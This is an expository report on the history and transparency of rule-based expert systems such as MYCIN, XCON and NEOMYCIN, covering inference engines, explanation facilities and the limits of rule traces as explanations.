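# Transparency and unpredictability in large rule-based expert systems

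## What is a rule-based expert system, and how does it run?

An expert system is a computer program that uses knowledge supplied by specialists to solve problems in a narrow field about as well as a human specialist would. In a rule-based expert system, most of that knowledge is written as if-then statements. The builders of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, define an expert system in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* as a program that should reach expert-level solutions, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily.

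The knowledge in an expert system is mostly rules of thumb, or heuristics. To open a safe with three dials, you could try every combination, which is certain to work but takes a very long time. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic that is quicker but may fail. Few medical problems have a practical procedure that is certain to work, so physicians reason largely by heuristics, and a program meant to reason at their level needs a way to store them.

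### The parts and the cycle

A *rule* is an if-then statement. When its conditions match the current facts, the program may carry out the rule's actions. In much of the literature, a rule is called a "production" and a program made of rules a "production system". A system's rules together form its *rule base*. The current facts are stored in *working memory*, which every rule can read and change. The *inference engine* is the part of the program that chooses and applies rules.

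In an ordinary program, one piece of code calls the next by name, in an order the programmer sets in advance. A rule can influence another only by leaving something in working memory that the other rule's conditions match, so an author can add or delete a rule without editing the rest. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* (1977), Davis and King consider this indirect interaction perhaps the most fundamental feature of the approach.

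Take a program that gives advice about a car that will not start. It has three rules:

- Rule 1: If the headlights are dim, then record that the battery is weak.
- Rule 2: If the battery is weak and the engine does not turn, then advise charging the battery.
- Rule 3: If the engine does not turn, then advise calling a mechanic, and stop.

Working memory starts with two facts: the headlights are dim, and the engine does not turn. The inference engine runs in cycles of match, choose and act. It compares the conditions of every rule with working memory and finds that Rules 1 and 3 match. Rule 2 does not, because working memory holds nothing yet about the battery. The inference engine can apply only one rule per cycle, which it picks by a method called *conflict resolution*. This example uses a crude method, in which the inference engine takes the first matching rule on the list and never applies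 a rule twice to the same facts. It picks Rule 1 and carries out its action, which adds "the battery is weak" to working memory.

On the second cycle Rules 2 and 3 match. Rule 2 comes first on the list, so the program advises charging the battery. On the third cycle only Rule 3 remains. The program advises calling a mechanic and stops.

The choice of conflict resolution method can change the system's advice even when the rules and facts stay the same. If the engine took the last matching rule on the list instead of the first, it would apply Rule 3 on the first cycle, advise calling a mechanic, and stop before reaching any conclusion about the battery. Real systems use subtler methods. XCON, for instance, relies on one that favors the more specialized rule.

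### Forward and backward chaining

The run above is an example of *forward chaining*, in which the engine starts from the facts and applies whichever rules match. In *backward chaining*, the engine starts from a goal and looks for rules that could establish it.

Suppose the same three rules are used to find out whether the owner should charge the battery, and working memory starts empty. The inference engine searches the "then" sides of the rules and finds that only Rule 2 bears on this goal. Rule 2 has two conditions, and each becomes a new goal. The first is that the battery is weak, which Rule 1 can establish if the headlights are dim. No rule concludes anything about the headlights, so the program asks the user whether they are dim, and the user answers yes. The second condition concerns whether the car's engine turns. No rule concludes anything about that either, so the program asks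 the user again. The answer satisfies the condition, and the program advises charging the battery. Rule 3 is never used because it has no bearing on the goal.

The forward run needed its facts at the start, while in the backward run the system collected facts along the way and asked only questions relevant to the goal. Backward chaining therefore suits a consultation, while forward chaining suits a job where the data arrive all at once, such as a customer's order.

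### MYCIN and XCON

Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. The program advised physicians on which organisms were likely to be causing a bacterial infection, at first mainly infections of the blood, and which drugs to prescribe. A specimen may show some bacterial growth within 12 hours, but a positive identification takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and treatment often cannot wait that long. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, described a version with about 200 rules; Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, put the number at 450. MYCIN chained backward, starting from a goal such as the identity of an organism and retrieving every rule relevant to it. It tried all of these rules unless one established the answer with certainty. If the rules could not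 establish a fact, the program prompted the physician for it. For laboratory results, which the physician was likely to have at hand, it prompted the physician before trying the rules. The physician could also type commands to have MYCIN explain its questions and conclusions.

Medical rules are seldom certain, so each MYCIN rule had a *certainty factor*, a number that expressed how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. Under one rule, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that an organism is bacteroides, a kind of bacteria that lives in the gut, if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract. Facts in working memory also had certainty factors, from −1 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true. To apply a rule with several conditions, the engine took the lowest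 value among them and, if it exceeded 0.2, multiplied it by the rule's own factor. In a sample consultation that Davis and colleagues printed, the physician was sure of the blood infection and the blood culture but gave the gastrointestinal entry only 0.6, so the rule would contribute 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in favor of bacteroides. MYCIN kept the evidence for and against each hypothesis separately and then summed the two, so several organisms could remain candidates at once. A total between −0.2 and 0.2 counted as unknown.

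MYCIN's builders derived certainty factors from probability theory, but the factors are not probabilities. In *The Organization of Expert Systems*, Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) report a common complaint that MYCIN had invented its own arithmetic when Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, was available. They say the problem with Bayes' rule is that it requires a lot of data, because one needs the probability of each observation given each disease. People who use it often assume that the observations are independent of one another, which weakens the claim that the method is rigorous.

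XCON checked and configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let its customers choose components individually, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) recounts that Digital described the problem to John McDermott and Michael Rychener of Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978, and McDermott set out to build a prototype. Many papers call the program R1; *R1 and Beyond* (Polit, 1984) gives XCON as its name inside Digital. The program took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing components, and produced diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine. According to *R1* (McDermott, 1980), customers could choose from about 420 components, each with about eight relevant properties. McDermott extracted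 480 rules from Digital's experts, of which 96 start a subtask and 384 extend a partial configuration. The main subtasks always ran in the same order, from a check for gross errors in the order to the cabling. XCON tracked the current subtask with a label in working memory called a *context*, which limits the rules that can apply. For example, one rule can apply only while the context is assigning a power supply. If there is a supply and room for it but no regulator of a certain type, the rule adds that regulator to the order. XCON chained forward, and for most of the task it never had to undo a step. Its rule base later grew to thousands of rules.

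A *knowledge engineer* turns experts' knowledge into rules and maintains them. The job was new enough that McDermott joked, in a footnote to the name R1, that four years earlier he couldn't even say "knowledge engineer". He ran XCON on a batch of orders and showed the results to Digital's configuration experts. When an expert found a mistake, the two of them talked until they could say in which situations the program's action was wrong and what it should do there. One such conversation usually yielded several rules, since the expert would bring up related cases. The work could be slow. Buchanan passed on an estimate from Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, that the rule base of Michie's own system grew by about two rules a week, including the time spent finding and correcting errors. Buchanan judged MYCIN's pace comparable.

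### Three meanings of "transparent"

Buchanan distinguished expert systems from other AI programs by their usefulness, high performance and transparency. Davis and colleagues had wanted from the start a program that was not a "black box". But "transparent" can mean at least three things here, and a system may be transparent in one sense but not in another.

Transparency can mean that a person can read each rule, which this report calls *readability*. A MYCIN rule uses the ordinary vocabulary of medicine and is supposed to state all the context it needs, so a physician who has never programmed can read the bacteroides rule and dispute it. Davis and colleagues found, however, that a rule with more than about six conditions becomes unwieldy. Because readability is a property of each individual rule, it need not suffer as the rule base grows.

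Transparency can also mean *traceability*, the ability to see afterwards which rules produced an answer. This requires a *trace*, a record of which rules the engine applied in one run, and in what order. For the forward run in the car example, the trace is Rule 1, Rule 2, Rule 3. MYCIN kept a more detailed record of this kind and drew its explanations from it. A trace covers only one completed run, so the car's owner could not tell from it that a different method of conflict resolution would have suppressed the advice about the battery.

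Finally, it can mean *predictability*, a person's ability to foresee what the system will do on a new case or after somebody changes a rule. Davis and King wrote that even for very simple tasks, a system's overall behavior "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules". To work it out, a reader has to keep the whole of working memory in mind and go through the entire rule base again at every cycle. Their example is a program by Donald Waterman that uses five rules to add two one-digit numbers. A few lines of conventional code can do the sum in a loop that any programmer can follow, but the rules need artificial symbols in working memory whose only purpose is to keep a rule from applying again later. Davis and King attribute the difficulty to the fact that no rule calls another, which is also what makes rules easy to add.

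The builders disagreed about which direction of chaining makes a system easier to understand. Davis and King thought backward chaining was the easiest to follow, since it resembles one way in which people reason, and that forward chaining with an elaborate method of conflict resolution was harder to understand. Buchanan insisted that an expert must be able to predict the effects of adding a new item, and in that respect he preferred the forward chaining of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program for chemistry, to MYCIN's backward chaining. Neither side measured anything; both relied on impressions from working on the programs. They may also have been judging different things, since a line of reasoning can be easy to follow after the program has produced it but hard to predict beforehand.

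Research on machine learning makes a similar distinction. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), distinguishes *decomposability*, which concerns the individual parts of a model, from *simulatability*, which concerns the model as a whole. He also includes the transparency of the training algorithm, but a hand-written rule base has no such algorithm. Decomposability is close to readability. Simulatability is closer to predictability, although it covers only whether a person could work through the model, not what happens when somebody changes it. A rule-based system with too many rules is not simulatable under the definitions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, however simple the rules are. One remedy is to keep the model small, as the experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) do by capping the depth of decision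 trees. Digital could hardly have capped XCON in the same way, because the rules had to cover whatever components the company sold.

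## How did MYCIN explain its conclusions?

MYCIN's reputation for transparency comes mainly from its *explanation facility*, the part of the program that answered questions about its reasoning. During a consultation, a physician could ask why the program needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. At the end, the physician could type further questions about the case in English.

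### Why the builders wanted explanations

Davis and colleagues believed that some earlier programs failed to win acceptance because their reasoning was so obscure that users had to accept or reject the advice without knowing the basis for it. Physicians had particular reason to object. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's edited retrospective, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), points out that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a recommendation, so they have to understand it first. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, note that non-experts can also learn from the explanations, and that experts who check the reasoning may find gaps in the rule base.

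MYCIN's builders chose rules partly so that the program could explain its conclusions. Many other medical programs of the time relied on statistics. Davis and colleagues thought such a program could explain a diagnosis only by printing the disease and a list of symptoms, with the probabilities before and after. If the list was long, the physician might not be able to tell how each symptom had contributed. A rule-based program could show a chain of separate steps, each in medical vocabulary. Davis and colleagues conceded in a note that programs based on decision theory can outperform human experts where reliable statistics exist. Their case for rules was strongest in fields such as infectious disease, where much depends on judgment.

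Edward Shortliffe, a physician and computer scientist on the project, added MYCIN's first explanation command, RULE, as a debugging aid. It printed the rule that had led the program to ask its current question, in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. At the weekly research meetings, the group realized that an English version would also give a physician some justification for the question, so they wrote a translator. The command and its translator were the entire explanation facility when the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973. Two years later, Davis and colleagues listed explanation among the original design criteria, but the retrospective chapter says that the idea grew gradually and that nobody could recall when it first came up.

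An essay by Gorry, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, persuaded the group to go further. Gorry's team had built a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure by decision analysis, which weighs the probability of each outcome against its value. The program made good decisions, but he thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. He wrote in 1973 that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions". It had to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction in terms a physician could understand, so that the expert could correct them. RULE fell short because it displayed a single rule without showing how it fitted into the rest of the reasoning. Randall Davis replaced it with WHY, which a user could repeat to follow the reasoning upward, and added HOW to follow it downward.

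### Rules that a program can read

MYCIN's rules were short pieces of LISP code that the inference engine could execute and other parts of the program could parse. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one, Rule 009, in both LISP and English. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round (coccus), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria.

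In LISP, the condition about shape is `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)`. The function SAME tests whether an attribute has a certain value. Its template gives the order of its arguments, which is object, attribute, then value. Another routine can use this template to identify the organism's morphology as the attribute and coccus as the required value.

MYCIN's builders wrote its rules from a library of about 60 components, each with an English phrase that had blanks to fill in. The program could therefore translate even a newly added rule into English without anyone writing a separate explanation. It could also search the rules by content. To find every rule that could identify Neisseria, it went to the list of rules that draw conclusions about an organism's identity and kept those with Neisseria in the value slot.

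MYCIN could explain a rule by reading the rule itself, but no part of the program could read the inference engine in the same way. Scott and colleagues instead wrote routines they called "specialists", one for each type of question, and built the necessary facts about the engine into each. Explanations of why the engine had tried or skipped a rule therefore depended on a programmer's description of the engine, and they could be wrong if somebody changed the engine without updating the specialists.

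Explaining anything outside the ordinary rules took extra work. For instance, MYCIN asked about positive cultures before negative ones, at first only because of the order of the rules in its code. Davis and colleagues later stated this ordering in a *meta-rule*, a rule about which other rules to try first, so that the program could display it. Parts of the dosage calculation were too mathematical to write as rules, and the group had to adapt that code specially to produce explanations. A few rules also fit the format poorly. Rules of the form "for each organism such that..." had to pass a set of items from their conditions to their actions, and their explanations were "somewhat murky".

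### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's trace, which its builders called the *history tree*, had the same structure as the program's search. Each goal had its own place in the tree, with a record of whether the program had asked the physician or tried rules. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule's condition raised a new goal, that goal went beneath the rule.

In Scott and colleagues' example, the program is trying to identify an organism from a blood culture. Rule 003, one of the rules that bear on the organism's identity, mentions its category, the broader group to which it belongs, so finding the category becomes a subgoal of finding the identity. Rule 037 can establish the category, but one of its conditions is that the patient did not catch the infection in a hospital. No rule can establish whether that is true, so the program asks the physician in the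 fifteenth question of the consultation.

Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. The program first prints its interpretation of this as a full question, since "why" alone can mean several things. It then explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category. Finally, it prints Rule 037, separating the conditions it has already established from the one it has yet to establish. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), but not whether the patient caught the infection outside the hospital. If so, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

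When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level in its reasoning and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

The HOW command moves down the tree. Every line of an explanation has a number, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism is facultative. The program then shows that Rule 027 assigned 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic, which means growing without oxygen. If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program prints "You said so", with a reference to question 11. A physician who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to the rule or answer they think is wrong.

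Climbing one rule at a time is tedious when some of the rules are little more than definitions. Davis and colleagues therefore let the user add a number to WHY, so that WHY 3 covered about a third of the distance to the top goal. They measured distance by the information in each rule, which they took to be the −log of its certainty factor. A definition has a certainty factor of 1 and so contains no information, while a rule at 0.8 contains about twice as much as a rule at 0.9. They admitted that the measure had no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities. They also thought a better measure would account for what the listener already knew.

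### Questions after the consultation

WHY and HOW followed the program's current line of reasoning, but a physician might also want to know about something the program did not do. A separate question answerer handled such questions in typed English. It replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words and compared the result with about 50 patterns to find the type of question. It then used the medical vocabulary to work out which facts or rules the question concerned. A routine specialized for that type of question looked up the answer in the rule base or the history tree.

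If the physician asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus, the specialist retrieved every rule that could have identified streptococcus. The published example has only one, Rule 033, which requires a round organism. The program had already established that this organism was a rod, so it never tried the rule.

In a longer example, the physician asks whether MYCIN obtained a complete blood count. It did not, because only Rule 109 uses the blood count and MYCIN had no reason to apply that rule. Rule 109 helps to decide whether the organism is a contaminant, meaning that it got into the sample by accident, and MYCIN never pursued that goal. When the physician asks why not, MYCIN lists six rules that would have needed this information, none of which succeeded. The physician picks Rule 159 and learns that it failed at its first condition, which requires some suspicion that the organism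 is a certain kind of Corynebacterium. The physician's last question is about the actual candidates, which are led by E. coli at 0.74. After three questions and two requests for details about a rule, the physician has still not looked into four of the six rules.

To produce such answers, the specialist has to work out when the engine would have needed a fact and then why that situation never arose, which takes more than replaying the trace. In another example, the program skipped Rule 112 because the rule would have led it in a circle, from the organism's identity through several other goals and back to the identity. The program could print the whole circle on request.

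The question answerer also kept no memory of the conversation, so the physician had to name the organism in every question. It could not determine whether two organisms were the same, so the physician had to ask for the identity of each and compare them. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the retrospective, new users needed some time to learn to phrase questions the program could handle.

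### Is a recap an explanation?

The facility displayed only parts of the rule base and accounts of what the program had done. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming this would reasonably explain the program's behavior. They said the assumption would be hard to prove formally, but gave three reasons to find it plausible. Diagnosis is largely deduction under uncertainty, which if-then rules express naturally. Backward chaining uses a familiar form of inference: if A then B; A; therefore B. And medical experts supplied the rules while trying to set down their own knowledge, so the rules should reflect accepted patterns of reasoning in steps of a sensible size.

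The argument from the experts works better for specialists than for the physicians MYCIN was supposed to advise, many of whom were not experts in infectious disease. Such a physician might follow every step of a rule without knowing why the rule is true, a gap that William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation facility, later criticized at length. Davis and colleagues argued that the explanations were already useful because it had become easier to ask the system what it had done than to trace the code by hand. This is a benefit to programmers, but not to physicians, who would never have traced the code.

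MYCIN's explanations depended largely on backward chaining. Davis and colleagues thought that a trace would be useful whatever method the engine used, but that the tree of goals made WHY and HOW natural. A program that chains forward builds no such tree. The builders chose backward chaining mainly for reasons other than explanation. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes the choice in large part to their wish to avoid having the program interpret free English. If the program asked all the questions, the physician could answer in a word or two. But the physician could not volunteer a crucial fact and had to wait for the program to ask about it.

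### Using the trace to correct the rules

Davis also used the trace to help experts find mistakes in the rule base. He wrote a program called TEIRESIAS so that a medical expert could correct MYCIN without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session.

MYCIN has named two likely organisms, E. coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert replies that Pseudomonas is wrong and that two others, Klebsiella and a kind of Proteus, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong answer and retrieves the rule behind it, Rule 184, which had concluded Pseudomonas partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have placed the organism among the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that might have led to that conclusion and marks the condition that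 failed in each. The expert accepts both rules and agrees that neither should have succeeded, so a rule must be missing.

By this stage the expert only has to supply one rule that would place this patient's organism among the Enterobacteriaceae. He types it in English, with two conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture comes from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS wrongly translates these into four conditions, and the expert edits the translation. The program then reports that similar rules usually include a condition about where the organism entered the body, and the expert agrees to add that it entered through the gastrointestinal tract.

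The rule base stores the new rule, Rule 383, along with the name of its author, the date, the patient's case and the reason for adding it. Davis required a reason because MYCIN's experts had occasionally "looked in astonishment" at an older rule that seemed to make little sense.

TEIRESIAS then ran the case again, and all three errors were gone. Now that the program could establish the category, Rule 184 failed and Pseudomonas disappeared. Another rule that had failed before now succeeded and added Klebsiella and Proteus. The expert had edited neither of these rules. Davis had TEIRESIAS rerun the whole consultation because people can rarely work out what a new rule will do, even for a single patient. The expert had used the trace to find the cause of an error, but needed the rerun to see what the correction changed, and the rerun covered only this patient.

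The session is a demonstration, not a test. Davis created the error by deleting an existing rule, and TEIRESIAS addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis", so the user knew the program thoroughly and presumably knew the answer. Davis also assumed that the inference engine was sound, that the fault lay in the rules, and that a brief introduction to backward chaining would be enough for an expert to follow the program's behavior. He called it a nontrivial assumption that someone could find an equally clear explanation for other kinds of engine.

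### What physicians wanted, and what they used

For most of the 1970s, the builders had only their intuition that physicians cared about explanations. In 1980 they ran a survey. Teach and Shortliffe report the answers of 146 physicians in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and received the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians, none of whom had signed up for the tutorial. Twenty-nine non-physicians at the tutorial also took part. Respondents rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should do on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers meant the ability was important.

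| A consultation program should... | Physicians' average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate the way physicians think | 0.64 |
| never make a mistake in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

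Physicians rated explanation first, and so did the non-physicians, at 1.78. Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians will reject a program that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate the advice, is stronger than the ratings support. Respondents judged each ability separately and never had to choose between an explanation and, say, a faster or more accurate program. The statement also didn't specify the kind of explanation, so the result is not evidence that respondents wanted traces in particular. Teach and Shortliffe say that they cannot generalize with certainty, because nearly all the respondents had academic ties, but they see no reason to expect a markedly different result nationwide.

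Experience with MYCIN could not settle the matter, because physicians never used it routinely in patient care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives several reasons, few of which concern the quality of its advice. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, funding to extend the rule base was hard to find, and the builders had become more interested in fixing the design in a new system. Above all, the builders expected physicians to find the program a nuisance. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of typed questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the computer was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics, although Davis and colleagues cited a finding that almost 90 percent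 of penicillin prescriptions in one recent year had been unnecessary.

Active research on MYCIN ended in late 1978, and over the next five years new antibiotics made its rules out of date. The builders acknowledged that they could not prove that explanations make a difference without a controlled study in a working clinic, and they never ran one with MYCIN. The program is good evidence that a rule-based system can produce explanations on demand, but very weak evidence that physicians will trust a system because of them. The group's next medical program, ONCOCIN, helped physicians manage chemotherapy and entered limited clinical use in 1981. Its designers concentrated on fitting it into the working day. It replaced a form that physicians had been filling in by hand, and a session lasted five to seven minutes.

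The explanation facility had wider influence than MYCIN itself. The Stanford group built it into EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical rules, to which developers could add rules for another field. Such tools became known as *shells*. Tong wrote in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990) that almost all commercial shells had adopted MYCIN's trace-based explanation. Tong gives no figures, but treats explanation as a standard feature that users expected.

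Tong adapted the idea for JEMAH, a machine translation system. JEMAH saved a snapshot of its work after each rule, so a user could see afterwards how it had translated a word. It could also go back to an earlier point, change a value and run again from there to show what would have happened under different conditions. Tong considered the full trace too cluttered even for linguists and the people who wrote the grammar rules. JEMAH's rules therefore had labels showing how important each was and which users it concerned.

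## What did MYCIN's explanations leave out?

A physician who typed WHY when MYCIN asked a question learned which rule had prompted the question and which goal that rule served. MYCIN could not explain why the rule was true, or why it was working on that goal before another. These gaps became obvious when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules.

Clancey's program, GUIDON, was a tutor that taught MYCIN's rules. He expected a fairly routine application, since experts had supplied the rules and the explanation facility already worked. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) calls it "completely surprising" how little the facility could do for a student. He had had an early hint in April 1975, three months after joining the project, when he wrote an essay asking why a one-line rule about the antibiotic tetracycline was so hard to understand.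 Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

MYCIN treated every WHY question as asking which rule the goal appeared in and what that rule concluded about. According to Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Davis pointed out in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense. Davis specifically mentioned that it lacked justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning.

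### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Strategy* is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses, such as considering the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones. *Structure* is the categories and relations that such a plan relies on, such as which causes of meningitis are common. *Support* is the reason a rule is true, often a causal process in the body.

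A rule about white blood cells shows how much medical knowledge MYCIN's rules could leave out. If a complete blood count is available and the white cell count is below 2.5 units, the rule gives evidence for E. coli (0.75), Pseudomonas (0.5) and Klebsiella (0.5). A physician can fill in the reasoning that a low count, called leukopenia, weakens the immune system and leaves the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three. MYCIN had no entry for leukopenia, and its rule base did not state that E. coli is a bacterium.

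MYCIN's rules included so little about how their terms were related that the terms' meanings could drift. The term "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination. MYCIN's answers stayed correct, but the rules that used the term became vaguer. A physician could read such a rule in plain English and still not know what it meant in this program. Clancey first thought a more principled notation would prevent the drift. By 1993 he believed drift happens whenever people keep adding to a rule base.

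### A rule that depends on the order of its conditions

Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and meningitis. It has five conditions:

1. The infection that requires therapy is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence for Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3), a common cause of pneumonia, or E. coli (0.2).

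The order of the conditions does not affect the rule's conclusions, but it can affect which questions the program asks. The engine checks the conditions from first to last and may ask about one it cannot yet settle. The age condition (condition 4), which Clancey calls a *screening clause*, comes before the alcoholism condition (condition 5) so that the program will not ask whether a small child drinks. If the two were swapped, the program might ask about drinking before it had the patient's age.

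Suppose MYCIN asks whether the patient is an alcoholic and the physician types WHY. Judging by the published transcripts, MYCIN would reply that the answer will help determine which organisms are causing the infection. It would list the first four conditions as established and show what would follow if the patient were an alcoholic. The age condition would look like the others, so a student could reasonably conclude that being over 17 is itself evidence for these organisms. If the patient is a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, the rule fails on age and never prompts the question. The question answerer could report afterwards that the age condition was false, but not that the condition rests on a rough social assumption. Clancey thought this assumption uncertain enough to need its own certainty factor.

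The first three conditions also control the order of the reasoning. About 40 meningitis rules begin with them, so the engine first establishes that the patient has meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then looks for particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible plan, but no part of the program states it. Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing a tree of the program's goals and listing the order in which the engine would settle them. WHY could show that one goal served another, but not why a rule's author had put its conditions in that order.

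Sometimes there was no reason for the order of MYCIN's questions beyond the order of its rules. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543, which concerns steroids.

Davis had also noticed the problem with conditions. In a note to his chapter *Explanation* (1980), he admits that MYCIN's explanations were sometimes cryptic because rule authors had ordered a rule's conditions to take advantage of the engine's behavior. The system kept no record of which rules had conditions ordered for this reason. Some decisions were not in the rules. The engine checked in advance whether a rule had a condition already known to be false, but *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter of the MYCIN retrospective, notes that users could not examine this check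 because it was in the engine's code.

### A rule without its reason

MYCIN's tetracycline rule stopped it from prescribing the drug to patients under 8. The rule existed because tetracycline builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The WHY command could at most print the rule and the goal it served, and the HOW command could report where the patient's age came from. No series of commands could produce the medical reason for the rule, because that reason was not in the rule base.

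The reason for a rule matters most when somebody ought to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, a physician who knows that the harm is discolored teeth may decide to give the drug anyway. With only the rule, the physician can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

Clancey gives another case in which the usual associations fail. People normally caught meningitis caused by the fungus Coccidioides by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the fungus there. An expert who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them.

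Many rules do not have this gap. Some identify an organism by its properties, some follow from definitions, and some record everyday facts, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. For these, Clancey thinks it is enough to tell the user which kind a rule is. Causal rules need more explanation, but it is hard to know how much. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. He suggests that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts, such as that people do not want black teeth. But when the group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively.

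The numbers on causal rules were also hard to interpret. According to Clancey, they generally combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who read 0.3 as a measure of likelihood alone would have been wrong, and the program could not separate the two factors.

In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argue that some of these omissions came from writing rules for efficiency. They give the example of a physician who asks about treating Pseudomonas in the blood. MYCIN's first choice is carbenicillin together with one of three other antibiotics, and its second choice is one of those three alone. It does not mention that the two drugs in the first choice reinforce each other. An expert would know this, but a novice might wonder whether the second drug is necessary. Wallis and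 Shortliffe add that users seldom used the command WHY followed by a number, which was supposed to summarize several rules.

### Trace and justification

A trace describes what a program did, while a justification explains why it was sensible. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares an expert system to a cook following a recipe. A program can perform well without containing the reasoning behind its rules, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

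In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the Digitalis Advisor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. They asked questions aloud as they used it, and he answered them himself. They asked how the program had calculated something and what its own questions meant. They also asked for justifications. One user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The trials were informal, but they recorded what people asked while using a program, which the MYCIN group's survey did not.

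The Digitalis Advisor could answer questions about its method by translating its code and traces into English, but not always well. In one published example, it printed that it had added myxedema, a thyroid disorder, to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Every step is accurate, but several are only bookkeeping, and the output contains no plain statement that the program is going to lower the dose.

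### Stating the strategy separately

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as a new system called NEOMYCIN. MYCIN already had some meta-rules, which ordered other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule made the engine try rules that mentioned Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mentioned gram-positive rods. The meta-rule left out both the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first, and the fact that Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause. Each other infection would need its own version of the meta-rule.

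NEOMYCIN's meta-rules do not name particular diseases. One meta-rule is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. Separate medical knowledge labels gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and Listeria as the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the causes with this label, adds them to its list of hypotheses and investigates each in turn. A low white cell count is relevant to gram-negative rods, but the program first asks more broadly whether the patient's defenses are weak, as a physician would.

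This design lets a program give a medical reason for the order of its questions, and a student can apply the same reason to other diseases. The design may also make the program easier to predict, because someone who knows that it considers common causes before unusual ones, and which causes are labeled common or unusual, has some idea of what it will investigate next in a new case. But Clancey defends the design on grounds of teaching and economy, and he gives no evidence about whether people could make such predictions.

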